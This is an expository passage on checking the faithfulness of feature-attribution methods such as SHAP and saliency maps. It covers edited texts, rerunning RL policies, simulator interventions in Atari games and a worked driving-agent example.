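Editing the input provides a third kind of known answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features extracted from a language model by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into many separate features. It tests whether the attributions pick out the features changed by an edit, using 100 pairs of texts that differ by a known insertion or removal. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The causal recovery column gives the correlation between the attributions and the measured effects.

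| Edit | Method | AUROC | Causal recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | SHAP for the single text | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Removal | Global SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Insertion | SHAP for the single text | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Insertion | Global SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.792 | 0.458 |

Global SHAP and integrated gradients share one row because their results were the same. For removals, the two methods agreed but did barely better than guessing. Such tests are narrow. An edit reveals which features changed between two texts, and a method might do well on insertions but still fail on the longer texts that people want explained.

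### Changing an input and rerunning the policy

A tester can check feature attributions directly against the trained agent's behavior. The tester overwrites one feature, runs the policy again and records the new action, then repeats this for several values and states. This requires no surrogate model or averaging over coalitions.

Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) turned to such direct queries in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* when SHAP values stopped being a reliable guide to an agent's actions. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) introduced the original SILVER method in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, where they argue that explanations of single decisions don't let users predict what an agent will do. SILVER groups states by their SHAP values, looks for the boundary between the groups and fits a simple rule to it. For an agent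 that balances a pole on a cart, the rule is a single linear formula. When Li and colleagues let this formula control the cart, it performed about as well as the original network.

Rerunning a rebuilt policy is a harder test than comparing scores, but success is weaker evidence for SHAP than it seems. Li and colleagues' proof that a boundary exists uses only the fact that SHAP values add up to the action minus its average, so it would also hold for any other way of dividing that total. A formula can also keep a cart balanced even if its individual pushes often differ from the network's.

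With more than two actions, a state can lie close to several groups, and distance between SHAP values no longer indicates which action the agent will take. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, Qian and colleagues took one boundary state for each of the 36 pairs of actions and ran the policy on each state to get its action. This gives correct labels, but 36 states are few for describing a policy with 16 features.

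Changing one feature at a time misses redundant causes, such as a red light and a near obstacle when either alone would lead to the same decision. It can also create states that never occur, and Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to such a state has no clear interpretation. They add that a trained network usually uses every available feature to some degree, so a test will rarely find that a policy is completely independent of a feature. Testing pairs of features reduces the problem of redundant causes, and using recorded states as replacements reduces the problem of unrealistic states.

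Researchers often condense many such changes into one faithfulness score to settle disagreements between attribution methods, but different scores favor different methods. Sarpong and Commey report that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, so the best method by one measure is often the worst by another. They recommend reporting several measures and where they disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight measures in a common framework and finds that they rest on different ideas of faithfulness. Some require the attribution scores to predict or track changes in the output, while others require only that disturbing the top features changes it. SHAP values multiplied by ten would pass the second requirement as easily as the originals, but would predict changes ten times too large.

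### Intervening in the simulator

Overwriting an input doesn't change the world, so to test a claim about obstacles, enemies or roads, the tester has to change those things and let the agent observe the result. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) did this with Atari-playing agents to study saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's output.

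"Exploratory Not Explanatory" reviews 90 papers and finds 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of these claims came with more direct evidence. The paper then writes claims in a form that an experiment could refute: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which results in a certain behaviour. It tests these claims in Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object.

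In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and people had concluded from this that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, so the highlighting depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

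In Amidar, where the player has to cover a maze while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlations between change in reward and change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they didn't show which changes would do harm.

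They also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, saliency had no consistent relation to distance, and when they intervened to move the enemies, the correlations stayed between −0.06 and 0.04. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them.

The tunnel and enemy experiments measured whether the maps changed as expected, not whether the agent aimed at tunnels or avoided enemies. An agent could aim well only at tunnels on one side of the screen. Measuring where the ball goes after each intervention would test the claim about behaviour directly.

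Interventions also have problems. Atrey and colleagues warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the tester intended. For instance, moving the player to a new position also changes its distance from every enemy. Repeated interventions don't work well on agents with memory, because the agent may remember the earlier state. Many agents also have no simulator that allows such changes.

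*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) extends the approach to robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. It changes one type of input during one phase of a task, lets the robot continue, and divides the effect on the outcome among these combinations of input and phase. Unlike SHAP on a single action, this includes the consequences of a wrong movement and any recovery from it. Because the method changes the robot's inputs and not the objects themselves, a large effect means that the robot needs the information, not that the corresponding object caused the outcome.

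### Testing two rankings of a driving agent

Suppose a car has a range sensor that overestimates the gap to an obstacle when the car tilts. A second sensor measures this error. With every quantity measured from its average,

range reading = true gap + tilt error

braking force = tilt error − range reading + 2 × speed.

The obstacle is 1 metre closer than average, the tilt error is 3 metres and the speed is 0.5 above average. The range reading is therefore 2, and the braking force is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

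Two researchers who don't know these formulas try to explain the braking. One uses marginal SHAP and gets +3 for the tilt error, −2 for the range reading and +1 for the speed. The other uses the method of Wang and colleagues, which changes a feature slightly and lets the others respond. Raising the tilt error also raises the range reading by the same amount, so the tilt error scores 0. The range reading scores 1 and the speed 2. The two methods rank the features in opposite order by size of score.

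If methods were judged by their agreement with SHAP, the second method would fail, with a rank correlation of −1. Integrated gradients, with the average state as its baseline, would pass because it gives the same scores as SHAP for a linear policy. The researchers then state what their rankings imply. The SHAP user claims that the car is braking hard mainly because it is tilted. The other researcher claims that the tilt makes no difference and that speed matters more than the gap.

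| Intervention | Range reading | Tilt error | Speed | Braking force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Overwrite the tilt input with its average | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Level the car in the simulator | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Move the obstacle to its average distance | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reduce the speed to its average | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Levelling the car does not change the braking, which refutes the SHAP user's claim. The claim that speed matters more than the gap needs rewording, because a one-unit change in speed has twice the effect of a one-metre change in the gap, but in this state each accounts for 1 of the 2 units of extra braking.

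The claim that tilt makes no difference is true only while the tilt sensor works. Overwriting the sensor's input lowers the force by 3, as SHAP indicates. An engineer who relied on the other ranking might remove the sensor as useless, and the car would brake too gently whenever tilt made an obstacle look farther away than it was.
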